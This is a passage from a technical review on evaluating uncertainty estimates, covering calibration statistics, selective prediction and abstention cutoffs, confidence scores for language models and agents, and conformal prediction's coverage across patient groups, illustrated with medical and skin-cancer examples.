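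The z-score test is therefore the better of the two, but it's unreliable for models that occasionally make very large errors. In those cases, Pernot considers intervals or full distributions the most promising alternative. Coverage is less sensitive to extreme errors because each miss counts once, however large it is. This is also a weakness in a safety-critical system, because a cyclist one metre outside the interval counts the same as one thirty metres outside it. The interval score distinguishes these misses, but a few extreme ones can dominate its average.

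### What a calibrated model would score

Unlike the mean squared z-score, which has a target of 1, the ENCE has no fixed target. Like ECE, it is positive by chance even for a perfectly calibrated model, so an evaluator needs a simulated reference value. An evaluator can simulate a classifier's outcomes from its reported probabilities alone, but simulating the errors of a numerical prediction also requires the shape of their distribution, which the standard deviation does not give.

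A calibrated model's average ENCE depends on the shape of its error distribution. With 100 cases per bin, the average is about 0.056 if the errors are normal. It is roughly 0.08 if they follow a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, with the same spread but heavier tails. An observed ENCE of 0.08 would therefore suggest miscalibration if the errors were normal, but not if they followed the t distribution.

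In *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024), Pernot found that the z-scores were clearly not normal in seven or eight of the same nine datasets, and that the reference value for the ENCE depended strongly on the assumed shape of the distribution. He advises simulating the reference value under at least two shapes. If the results differ by more than their statistical uncertainty, the statistic can't serve as a pass-or-fail test. Even comparisons between models need the same number of cases and the same bins.

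### Choosing among the measures

Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the quality of the quantified uncertainty for (re)calibration*, compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, using ensembles of five small neural networks. On the real data, log loss and the interval score ranked the datasets almost exactly as the plain prediction error did, and their rankings correlated negatively with the ENCE's (a rank correlation of −0.45). Proper scores from different datasets are not comparable, which makes this disagreement less alarming.

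The next experiment is more troubling because it compared each model before and after recalibration, using four standard methods on the models for the 16 real datasets. For nearly every combination, at least one measure improved while another got worse. A researcher could present almost any adjustment as a success by reporting only the measures that improved.

To find out which measures respond to real miscalibration, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated calibrated predictions and then distorted both the predicted values and the standard deviations by up to 10%. They repeated this 100 times per dataset and counted how often each measure got worse by at least 3%:

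| Measure | Share of runs in which it detected the distortion, lowest to highest dataset |
|---|---|
| Coverage alone | 0% to 100% |
| ENCE | 66% to 100% |
| Coverage width-based criterion | 64% to 100% |
| Log loss | 97% to 100% |

Log loss barely changed when only the standard deviations were wrong, although it looks best here. The *coverage width-based criterion* is the average width of the intervals, multiplied by a penalty if coverage is below target. It detected the distortion in at least 96% of runs on every dataset but one. However, with the usual settings the penalty doubles the score as soon as coverage falls below 95%, so a tiny chance difference in coverage can change the score a lot. The criterion also evaluates only one confidence level.

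Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE, with at least 500 to 1,000 test cases. They were asking a different question from Pernot, so their recommendation does not contradict Pernot's. Their experiment shows that the ENCE usually rises when a model's calibration gets worse, which makes it useful for comparing two estimators on the same data. That result does not establish what ENCE value is low enough to accept.

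### Blood pressure from a pulse of light

Smartwatches and finger clips shine light into the skin and record how much comes back as the blood pulses. Bench and colleagues trained networks to estimate blood pressure from ten seconds of this signal and compared several ways of measuring the uncertainty of the estimates. In one version of the test, the 1,293 patients also appeared in the training data. Overall, the 95% intervals from one ensemble contained the true pressure almost exactly 95% of the time.

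A doctor may act on only one or a few readings. Suppose a device's 95% intervals always contain the true value for 95% of patients and never for the other 5%. Its overall coverage is correct, but repeating the measurement won't help a patient in the second group. Checking coverage separately for each patient would reveal the problem. Bench and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an estimator by its calibration at each level of uncertainty and within relevant groups, as well as by its accuracy. Presenting this work in *Evaluating uncertainty calibration in deep learning*, Desai and Bench add that medical uncertainties should be reliable when only a few measurements inform each decision.

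Their test of that last property is weaker. They concluded that none of the methods was reliable at small scale because individual errors scattered widely when plotted against reported uncertainties. But some scatter is unavoidable. If a standard deviation of 10 mmHg is exactly right and the errors are normal, about a quarter of them will still be smaller than 3 mmHg and about a tenth larger than 16 mmHg. Bench and colleagues acknowledge that no robust numerical measure of reliability exists for individual predictions.

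A second version of the test used 144 patients who were not in the networks' training data. The researchers tried conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out cases to adjust the intervals. This should have brought coverage closer to the target, but for one network the coverage of the 68% intervals for systolic pressure fell from 65% to 59%. The adjustment was based on only 45 patients, who may have differed too much from the 144, though the researchers could not rule out that they had applied the method incorrectly.

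The number of patients also limits how precisely such a test can measure coverage. The 144 patients supplied 57,600 recordings, or 400 each, and recordings from one person tend to have similar errors. A confidence interval calculated as if the recordings were independent will be much too narrow, so the evaluator should calculate it by resampling whole patients.

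## Does the uncertainty single out the errors well enough to decide when to abstain?

A clinic might let a model read the easy scans and pass the rest to a radiologist. This is *selective prediction*, in which a model answers when its uncertainty is below a cutoff and abstains otherwise. It only helps if the scans the model passes on include most of those it would have misread. Good calibration doesn't ensure this, because a forecaster who gives every patient a 10% risk can be well calibrated and still have no way to choose whom to refer.

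### Answering only the surest cases

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 of them wrong. The evaluator sorts the scans from least to most uncertain and works out the error rate at several cutoffs:

| Scans answered | Coverage | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |
| 700 | 70% | 21 | 3.0% |
| 900 | 90% | 60 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10.0% |

*Coverage* here means the share of cases that the model answers. (For error bars, it means the share of intervals that contain the true value.) A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate against coverage. An *accuracy-rejection curve* presents the same information by plotting accuracy against the share of cases handed over.

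A perfect ordering would put all 100 errors last, so the model could answer 900 scans without a mistake. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real models fall short of this ideal and split the shortfall into several parts, including bad ordering and noise in the cases themselves. Suppose 200 of the scans are so ambiguous that any reader would get half of them wrong, and the other 800 are clear. Even a model that knew every true probability could answer only the 800 clear scans without risking a mistake, because it couldn't tell which of the ambiguous ones it would get wrong.

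The most common summary of the ordering is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ordering gets 1. The model in the table gets about 0.83 if the order within each group is random. The model that gave every true probability would get 0.94.

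AUROC doesn't measure how many errors a model makes, so it can fall even when the model improves. Suppose the developers fix all 40 errors among the 100 most uncertain scans and change nothing else. The AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.71 because the remaining errors have lower uncertainty, but the new model is at least as accurate on the scans it keeps at every uncertainty cutoff.

Another option is to average the error rate over all levels of coverage, which gives the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) objects that this gives too much weight to the most confident errors. With 1,000 cases, an error on the single most confident answer counts about 11 times as much as an error halfway down the list, because it affects the error rate even when the model answers only a handful of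 cases. The paper proposes dividing the errors by all cases instead of by the answered ones, which reduces the ratio to 2. The result is the average share of cases that end in an undetected error. For the model in the table, it falls from 0.020 to 0.018 after the developers' fix, which is the right direction. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to this measure substantially changed the ranking on five.

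An average over all cutoffs is useful for comparing methods, but a clinic that plans to hand over 30% of its scans needs the error rate at 70% coverage.

### The right order with the wrong numbers

Suppose a calibrated model reports an error risk of 0.8% for one group of scans, 1.6% for another and 10% for a third. If every reported risk were halved, to 0.4%, 0.8% and 5%, the scans would stay in the same order, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve wouldn't change. But the model would then make twice as many errors as it predicted.

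The effect of the halved risk estimates depends on how the clinic sets its cutoff. If its radiologists have time for 20% of the scans, it can send them the most uncertain 20%, and the halving doesn't change which scans those are. If it lets the model answer whenever the estimated error risk is below 1%, the model will answer scans whose real risk is 1.6%, because their estimated risk is 0.8%.

Recalibrating a model may not help it decide when to abstain. Rabanser and Papernot show that if recalibration preserves the order of the scores, the model answers the same cases at each level of coverage. The popular method of *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. In their tests with three networks on photographs in 100 categories, it consistently reduced the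 ECE but barely brought the ordering closer to the ideal. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changes which cases look uncertain. Recalibration can even worsen the ordering if it rounds many different scores to the same value, because the choice among those cases then becomes random.

### When an error costs 100 and a handover costs 1

The engineer C. K. Chow studied abstention in 1957, for machines that read printed characters. Chow's rule sets the cutoff by comparing the harm from an error with the harm from a handover. If an error is 100 times as harmful as a handover, the model should answer only when the risk of error is below 1%, because at 1% the expected harm from answering equals the harm from a handover.

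This standard is hard to meet. For the 1,000 scans in the table, having the model answer all of them would cost 10,000, and handing them all over would cost 1,000. Having it answer only the 500 it is most confident about would also cost 1,000, with 500 for the five errors and 500 for the handovers. Despite its AUROC of 0.83, the model therefore saves nothing compared with handing over every scan, unless the clinic can find a still safer group within those 500.

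The rule also relies on small probabilities being accurate. Suppose cases with a reported risk of 1% have an actual risk of 3%. The average loss from answering one is then 3 instead of the expected 1. If these cases are a tenth of the total, they add only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the ECE. Nobody would notice that increase, because chance alone produced an average ECE of about 0.015 for a calibrated model in the earlier example with 1,000 cases. But out of 10,000 cases, the model would answer 1,000 with this underestimated risk and make 30 errors. The total loss would be 3,000, compared with 1,000 for handing the same cases over.

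Checking only the cases near the cutoff works much better. Among 300 test cases with a reported risk close to 1%, a calibrated model should make about 3 errors, while this one would make about 9. An evaluator who raises an alarm at seven or more errors would catch the problem about four times in five, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. Finding 300 cases near the cutoff would take about 3,000 test cases in total.

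Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to every handover, but radiologists make mistakes too. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe a more general rule, under which the model hands over only when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Suppose a scan is so blurred that the model and the radiologist would each get it wrong 40% of the time. If an error has a loss of 100 and asking adds 1, the expected loss is 40 for answering and 41 for handing over, so the most uncertain cases are not always the ones worth referring.

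If an estimator's scores are not probabilities, developers can choose the cutoff from held-out data. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) did this for models that control a computer by clicking on the screen, where a wrong click might approve a payment. The system samples ten clicks from the model for the same instruction and measures how widely they scatter. It then looks for the most permissive cutoff that keeps an upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted clicks below a user-chosen level. Such a limit strictly holds for a cutoff fixed in advance, and searching through many cutoffs makes it more likely that one passes by chance. In the paper's repeated tests, however, the error rates stayed below the chosen level.

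The error limits were high. The strictest limit for which Wang and colleagues report the whole system's accuracy was 34%, and one of the six models could not meet even a 42% limit. No cutoff can meet a strict limit if too many wrong clicks look as certain as right ones. Handing over the less certain clicks still improved accuracy. One small model was right 52.4% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right 53.3%. When the small model kept its surest clicks and passed the rest to Gemini, accuracy rose to 58.7%.

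A 1% limit would require much stronger evidence. The evaluator would need at least 299 accepted test cases with no errors to conclude with 95% confidence that the model's error rate on accepted cases is below 1%.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Unlike a classifier, which produces a probability for each possible answer, a language model writes text. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods for getting a confidence score from a language model into four families.

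- *Token probabilities.* A language model writes one word or word fragment (a *token*) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer.
- *Agreement among samples.* The user asks the same question several times and checks how many answers mean the same thing. If eight of ten answers name Paris, in whatever wording, the agreement is 80%.
- *Stated confidence.* The model writes down how sure it is, in words or as a number.
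- *Internal states.* Researchers look for signs of uncertainty in the model's internal activity while it writes.

Each of these measures can fail. If a model makes the same mistake ten times, its answers agree perfectly. Multiplying token probabilities gives a score that depends heavily on the answer's length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.08.

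### Judging which answers are wrong

To compute an AUROC, the evaluator needs to know which answers were wrong, and for free text that is a matter of judgement. Many studies have used automatic rules that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the answer's six words matches. A common overlap score is then 0.29, which is below the usual cutoff of 0.5, so the evaluator would count a correct answer as wrong.

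The probability of a whole answer is lower for long answers. If that probability is used as the uncertainty score, the score and the rule both penalise the longer sentence, so the score appears to have detected an error. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that a shared bias of this kind systematically distorts the AUROC. They then scored eight uncertainty methods under seven correctness rules, using four models and four sets of questions, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the rule. Answer length alone was competitive under several of the word-overlap rules, but it came last when another language model judged correctness. The judge models also agreed best with human annotators' labels for 450 answers.

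Labelling mistakes do less damage to a comparison if they are random. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the effect. If equal numbers of answers are right and wrong, and 10% of the labels flip at random, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74. Every method's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion of its distance from 0.5, so the methods keep their ranking if there is enough data.

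Researchers can also make a favoured method look better through their choice of rule. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured this effect by picking the most favourable rule for each method. A score based on the least probable token in the answer finished in the top three on 12.5% of the benchmarks under their reference rule, and on 50% under the most favourable one. Even answer length, used as a score, rose from 31% to 56%. They recommend averaging the results over several judge models with different instructions, since using four judges roughly halves the variation from the choice of judge. Tasks with exactly checkable answers, such as mathematics and computer code, are better still. Using the same model to judge answers and produce the uncertainty score is a particular weakness, because its mistakes in the two roles are likely to coincide.

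Scores also come on different scales. A stated confidence might run from 0 to 100, while the logarithm of an answer's probability can be any negative number. ECE cannot compare these directly, so evaluators use measures that depend only on order, such as AUROC and the *prediction-rejection ratio*. This ratio is the improvement from rejecting uncertain answers, as a fraction of the improvement from a perfect ordering. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ordering. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) found that 16 methods all got worse when questions were ambiguous or had several valid answers. It stops at a rejection rate of 75%, so its ratios are not comparable with those from studies that go up to 100%.

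If an uncertainty score is on an arbitrary scale, none of these measures can show which score corresponds to a 1% risk of error. To find that score, developers have to use labelled cases to convert scores into probabilities, then test whether those probabilities are calibrated.

### Forty-six estimators and no general winner

The largest of these comparisons, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), tested 46 uncertainty estimators on three models and four tasks. The tasks were to work from a supplied document, answer short factual questions, write long factual passages, and refuse questions about things that do not exist. A *hallucination* here is a statement without support in the source the model was meant to rely on. Depending on the task, that source is either a supplied document or the knowledge the model should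 have picked up in training. Even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the model was meant to rely on a document that does not support it.

Most estimators identified wrong answers to the short questions moderately or very well, but on the tasks with a supplied document, the typical estimator was only slightly better than chance. A method's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another. For the same model, the *rank correlation* between tasks (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. Between models on the same task, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.71. The worst-performing methods were more consistent than the best. Methods that measure how unusual an answer looks compared with training examples were often near the bottom, perhaps because a model's hallucinations look much like its other statements.

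Answer length again affected the results, but this time it was partly a real warning sign. Human annotators had marked the unsupported statements in the answers based on documents. For one model, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained such a statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 estimators. Among answers of similar length, the count was close to useless, as expected. Two of the best estimators stayed informative at every length for one model but fell to about chance or below for the other two models, which the overall AUROC alone would not show.

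Agnimo and colleagues used three small models from 2023 because they needed human-annotated answers from models whose token probabilities they could compute. The best estimators may well be different for current models. The more useful finding is that the best estimator varied, which means a developer has to test an estimator on the model and task she intends to use it for.

### Agents that take many steps

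A language-model *agent* works through a task in steps, such as searching for documents, running programs or clicking on a website. A warning after the last step comes too late to prevent an error such as a mistaken payment, so it is more useful to estimate, at each step, the probability that the whole task will succeed.

Multiplying the confidence of the separate steps does not reliably give the probability that the whole task succeeds, even if every step is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so the product is 25%. If both steps always succeed or fail together, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If one succeeds exactly when the other fails, the task never succeeds.

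Most agent benchmarks publish overall success rates instead of the full record of each run. Lin and colleagues propose a protocol that needs a record of each run's steps but only one label per run, the final outcome. At every step the agent states its probability of eventual success, and the evaluator compares these forecasts with the outcome. The evaluator should report results separately for early and late steps, and should resample whole runs when computing confidence intervals, because all the forecasts in a run share one outcome.

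The test used 300 questions that require an agent to combine facts from several articles, with at most six steps per question. The calibration error over all steps was 0.125, but the agent's forecasts were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high among the runs that reached the sixth. Easy questions had finished by then, so most of the remaining runs were failures, and the agent did not lower its forecasts enough. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly, but its calibration error was about twice as large and it was overconfident at every step.

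A longer test used a simulated household in which agents had up to 50 steps to carry out a chore. The evaluators compared the agents' forecasts with a very simple rival that predicts success from the step number alone:

| Forecast of success | Qwen3.5-9B: AUROC | Qwen3.5-9B: calibration error | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the agent | 0.53 | 0.209 | 0.29 | 0.650 |
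| Stated, then recalibrated | 0.55 | 0.008 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.73 | 0.193 | 0.66 | 0.093 |
| Step number alone | 0.76 | 0.021 | 0.77 | 0.009 |

The step number does well because successful runs tend to finish early. Anyone who used the Llama agent's own forecasts to choose which runs to stop would have done worse than choosing at random. Recalibration reduced the agent's calibration error almost to zero, but it did so by turning every forecast into nearly the same number, about 11%, which is little help in deciding which runs to stop. On the question-answering task, Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step number did. A baseline like the step number must use only what is known when the forecast is made. This rules out the final length of a run, which predicts failure very well but is known only once the run is over.

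The household simulator includes a planner that calculates how far the agent is from its goal after each action, so it can show where a run went wrong, which the final outcome cannot. In the runs with a mistake, the first mistake came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both agents were about 85% confident in that action. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, but no more than one in ten ended in success, often because the agent had used up too many steps.

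Whether to step in depends on whether stepping in would help, as well as on the risk of failure. Two runs can have the same 40% risk when asking the user a question would prevent failure in one, but the other has already sent the payment. To find out whether handovers help, an evaluator has to compare outcomes with and without them. She also needs the runs without handovers to check calibration, because she can't see whether a risky run would have failed if the estimator stopped it.

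## How can a good average hide failures on the cases that matter most?

An uncertainty estimator can pass a test on average and still fail one group of patients badly. This can happen even with *conformal prediction*, a method with a mathematical guarantee of coverage. Developers can add it to almost any model. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues began developing it in the late 1990s.

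### Intervals built from past errors

The simplest version is *split conformal prediction*. Suppose a hospital wants 90% intervals for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The developers go through four steps:

1. They divide their past patients into two parts and train the model on the first.
2. They run the model on the second part, the *calibration set*, and record the size of each error.
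3. They sort these n errors from smallest to largest and pick the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new patient, they report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

With 99 calibration patients, q is the 90th smallest error. A new patient from the same population adds a hundredth error, which is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the ranking. Her interval contains the true value if her error lands in one of the first 90 places, so coverage is 90%. For a tolerated miss rate α, the general guarantee is

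P(the interval contains Y) ≥ 1 − α.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that if no errors tie, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For diagnoses, developers replace the error with a score for how badly each diagnosis fits, such as 1 minus the model's probability for it. The prediction set then contains every diagnosis with a score of at most q.

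The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model gets a large q and wide intervals. But the calibration cases and the new case have to be *exchangeable*, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one population are exchangeable. Using the model at another hospital can break this condition.

### Two averages inside the guarantee

The promised 90% is partly an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With 99 calibration patients, the intervals' coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and it falls below 85% about 6% of the time. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, warn that a user who asks for 90% may get about 85% for this reason. More calibration data reduces this variation, to a standard deviation of about 1 point with 1,000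 patients.

The 90% is also an average over patients, and more data doesn't help with that. Suppose the intervals contain the true value for 92% of patients in a large group, which makes up 95% of the population, and for only 52% of patients in the remaining 5%. Overall coverage is

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 87.4% + 2.6% = 90%.

In a test on 1,000 patients, 100 true values would fall outside their intervals, as promised, but 24 of those misses would come from the 50 patients in the small group. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a similar example from dermatology, in which the 5% with poor coverage are black patients.

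If average coverage is 90%, the smaller a group is, the lower its coverage can be. A group with half of all patients must have at least 80% coverage, because otherwise even perfect coverage of the other half would leave the average below 90%. A group with a tenth of patients or fewer could have 0% coverage.

Uneven coverage is common because the basic method uses the same q for everyone. In the earlier example, a blood-pressure model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 mmHg for younger patients and 13 mmHg for older ones, with equal numbers of each. Split conformal prediction would give everyone an interval of about 17 mmHg on either side of the prediction, which covers nearly all the younger patients but about 80% of the older ones.

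### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

Statisticians call the average over all patients *marginal coverage*. What a patient would like is *conditional coverage*, which means that the intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time for people with exactly her inputs:

P(the interval contains Y | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every x.

Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that when inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. For any patient record x and any outcome y, however absurd, we can imagine a second world that is identical to the real one except that, with a probability ε too small for anyone to notice, a patient has exactly the record x and the outcome y. Everyone in that world with exactly the record x has the outcome y, since any other exact match has zero probability.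 A method with guaranteed 90% conditional coverage must therefore include y in its interval for x at least 90% of the time in that world.

But a dataset of n patients from the second world includes one of these special cases with probability at most nε. If ε is small enough, nobody could tell from the data which world it came from, so the method's interval has to include y about 90% of the time in the real world too. The same argument works for every possible y, so a method that protects against all such cases gives intervals of infinite average length, which are useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this is true for well-behaved data as well as strange data.

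A more modest aim would be 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone. These miss 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss fell in the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there would be only 5%. If the errors are normally distributed, such intervals are about 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, and if extreme errors are common, they can be much wider still. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, proved that no method can achieve this aim with substantially narrower intervals on average. The difficulty is that "every group" includes groups with no medical meaning that someone could assemble only in hindsight.

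These results mean that nobody can guarantee good conditional coverage in advance for all populations, though a particular model may still have it on a particular population. Guarantees are possible if the inputs take only a few values, or if the developers name the groups they care about beforehand. Developers can also assume that the probabilities of the outcomes change smoothly with the inputs, but coverage is then only approximately right and improves as the data grow.

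### A separate calibration for each group

If the developers can name the groups, they can run the four steps with a separate q for each one. This is called *Mondrian* conformal prediction, and it guarantees 90% coverage within every group, but each group needs enough calibration data. With only 8 calibration patients in a group, q would be the ninth smallest of eight errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite 90% interval needs at least 9 patients per group, and a finite 95% interval needs at least 19. Even with 9 patients, the coverage of a 90% interval varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

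Four age bands, two sexes and six skin types make 48 groups, and each needs its own calibration patients. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital that had that much extra data might do better to train the model on it.

Groups can also overlap, since one patient may be both over 80 and diabetic. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a q for each sufficiently large group that the patient belongs to and using the largest q. They show that the intervals stay reasonably narrow if the collection of groups is simple compared with the number of calibration cases.

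### Melanoma and the common mole

Developers can also group cases by the correct answer. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to recognise seven skin conditions and calibrated the prediction sets on 500 images. Overall coverage was on target, but the sets contained the right answer too often for nevi (common moles) and too rarely for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma. A clinic would want higher coverage for those six conditions than for moles.

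A model can meet its target for conditional coverage and still miss melanomas. If 95% of patients with a certain type of image have a mole, 5% have melanoma, and nothing in the image separates them, a prediction set containing only "mole" is right for 95% of these patients. That exceeds a 90% target, but the set misses every melanoma in the group. A clinic that wants coverage for each diagnosis therefore has to require it separately.

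The Mondrian approach can guarantee coverage for each diagnosis separately. To decide whether "melanoma" belongs in a patient's set of possible diagnoses, the developers compare its score with the scores of past melanoma patients only. At least 90% of future melanoma patients will then have "melanoma" in their sets. If the calibration data contain fewer than about ten melanomas, the method always includes the diagnosis, which is safe but gives the doctor no information.

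The same problem affects any test with few possible answers. With two diagnoses, a method can reach 90% coverage by giving a single correct answer for 80% of patients, both answers for 10% and a single wrong answer for 10%, or by giving both answers for 90% and a single wrong answer for 10%. When Mehrtens and colleagues merged their seven conditions into benign and malignant, most of the sets were uninformative. An evaluator who reports coverage by diagnosis should therefore also report how many sets contain a single answer.

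### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well conformal intervals work for the patients at highest risk. They used two forecasting models and two groups of volunteers, of 400 and 658 people. Each model used data from a single visit to predict brain-scan measurements and cognitive scores one, two and four years later. A later visit counted as a success only if every measurement fell within its interval. Before looking at coverage, the researchers chose one subgroup to check for each of nine attributes, such as age, diagnosis and genetic risk. They chose the highest-risk subgroup for every attribute except sex.

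They compared one q for everyone with a separate q for each group. The table gives results for some groups in the smaller cohort, with a target of 90%. The last column shows coverage after the repairs described below.

| Group | Visits tested | One q for everyone | Separate q | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
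| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| Low score on a memory and thinking test | 45 | 88.9% | 71.1% | 88.9% |
| Score above 4 out of 18 on a dementia severity scale | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |

In 57 of the 68 combinations of group, model and target, at least one of the two standard methods fell more than a percentage point short of the target. (The paper's abstract attributes all 57 failures to the single q, but its detailed results show a failure rate of 44% for that method and 71% for a separate q.) With a single q, coverage for groups defined by genetic risk or severity of disease was 6.1 points below target on average. Groups defined by age, sex, education or race were on target on average, but coverage was about 5 points too low for people over 80 and up to 9 points too low for people with little education.

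A single row of the table is weak evidence. Coverage of 82.5% on 40 visits means 33 successes where 36 were expected, and chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about one time in ten. The pattern across many groups, two models and two cohorts is more convincing.

Zhong and colleagues trace the failures to two mechanisms. One is that some groups have unusually large errors, so a q based on all patients is too small for them. Among the larger groups, coverage was lower the further a group's own q exceeded the general one (correlation −0.83). Collecting data from more patients of every kind would not change this.

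The other mechanism is rarity, which affects the separate q. When a group had too few calibration cases, the researchers used its largest observed error instead of an infinite interval, which a clinician couldn't use. Coverage for a group with n calibration cases is then n/(n + 1) on average, or 80% with four cases. The observed coverage followed this formula closely, so the very low figures in the "separate q" column come partly from the decision to report a finite interval.

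Giving each group its own q fixes the first problem but makes the second worse, so the researchers combined three repairs. They kept the separate q. They also pooled errors from ten rounds of training, always using a model that had not been trained on the patient being predicted, which enlarged a typical group's calibration set from about 17 visits to about 78. Finally, they never let a group's q fall below the general one. With these repairs, 91% of the groups met the target, and the typical interval was 1.2 times as wide as the general one. For people who scored above 4 on the dementia scale, it was about twice as wide. Pooling also weakens the formal guarantee, which for a 90% target drops below 80%, so the evidence for the repairs is mainly the measured coverage.

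Some groups were too small for the repairs to reach the target coverage. Only about 12 calibration visits came from people who both carried the risk gene and scored above 4 on the dementia scale, and these patients' futures were among the hardest to predict. With a 90% target, the single q gave them 64% coverage, and a q based on all carriers of the gene gave 73%. With a 95% target, all three repairs together reached about 91%. No adjustment of this kind can guarantee 95% coverage from fewer than 19 cases.

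### Calibration within many groups at once

For probabilities, the counterpart of group-wise coverage is *multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. The developers list a collection of groups, which may overlap, and require calibration inside each one:

P(Y = 1 | q(X) = v, X in group g) = v, for every reported value v and every group g.

Here q(X) is again the reported probability. The forecaster who gives everyone a 10% risk fails this test if the disease rate in any listed group differs from 10%.

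*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) calculates how much data is needed to build a multicalibrated predictor. If ε is the calibration error developers will tolerate, ordinary calibration needs a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², because developers only have to estimate the base rate and report it to everyone. Multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ in the worst case, if the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks, so halving the error requires eight times as much data instead of four. For a fixed list of groups, the amount of data is again proportional to 1/ε², but the simple method that achieves this estimates a separate rate for every combination of group memberships, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

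Like the ECE, the error measure in these results gives little weight to small groups. If the model's probabilities for 1% of patients are all 50 percentage points too high, the weighted error for that group is only 0.005. A clinic that cares about rare patients needs to measure the unweighted error within each group, which requires enough patients in each.

### Finding a weak group that nobody has named

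All of these approaches protect only the groups that someone has thought to list. The weak group might be patients with a combination of kidney function and medication that nobody checked. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) turns the search for such groups into a prediction problem. The evaluator marks each test case as a hit if the interval contained the true value and a miss if it didn't, then trains a separate classifier to predict hits from the patient's inputs.

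If coverage is 90% for every kind of patient, no classifier can forecast the hits better than a constant forecast of 90%. If a classifier beats that forecast on cases it wasn't trained on, by more than chance would explain, coverage must vary with the inputs. Its advantage under a proper scoring rule is the *excess risk of the target coverage* (ERT). Braun and colleagues recommend a version that estimates the average distance between each patient's true coverage and 90%. The classifier only has to identify whether each patient's coverage is above or below 90%, which takes less data than estimating the exact coverage.

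They tested it on artificial data with eight input variables, of which only the first affected how much the outcomes varied. One set of intervals had the same width for everyone, so coverage was uneven, with a true average distance of 0.098. The other had exactly 90% coverage for every input. With 1,500 test cases, the results were:

| Check | Uneven coverage | Even coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 |
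| Average gap across clusters of similar inputs | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Coverage in the worst slice of the data | 74% | 79% |

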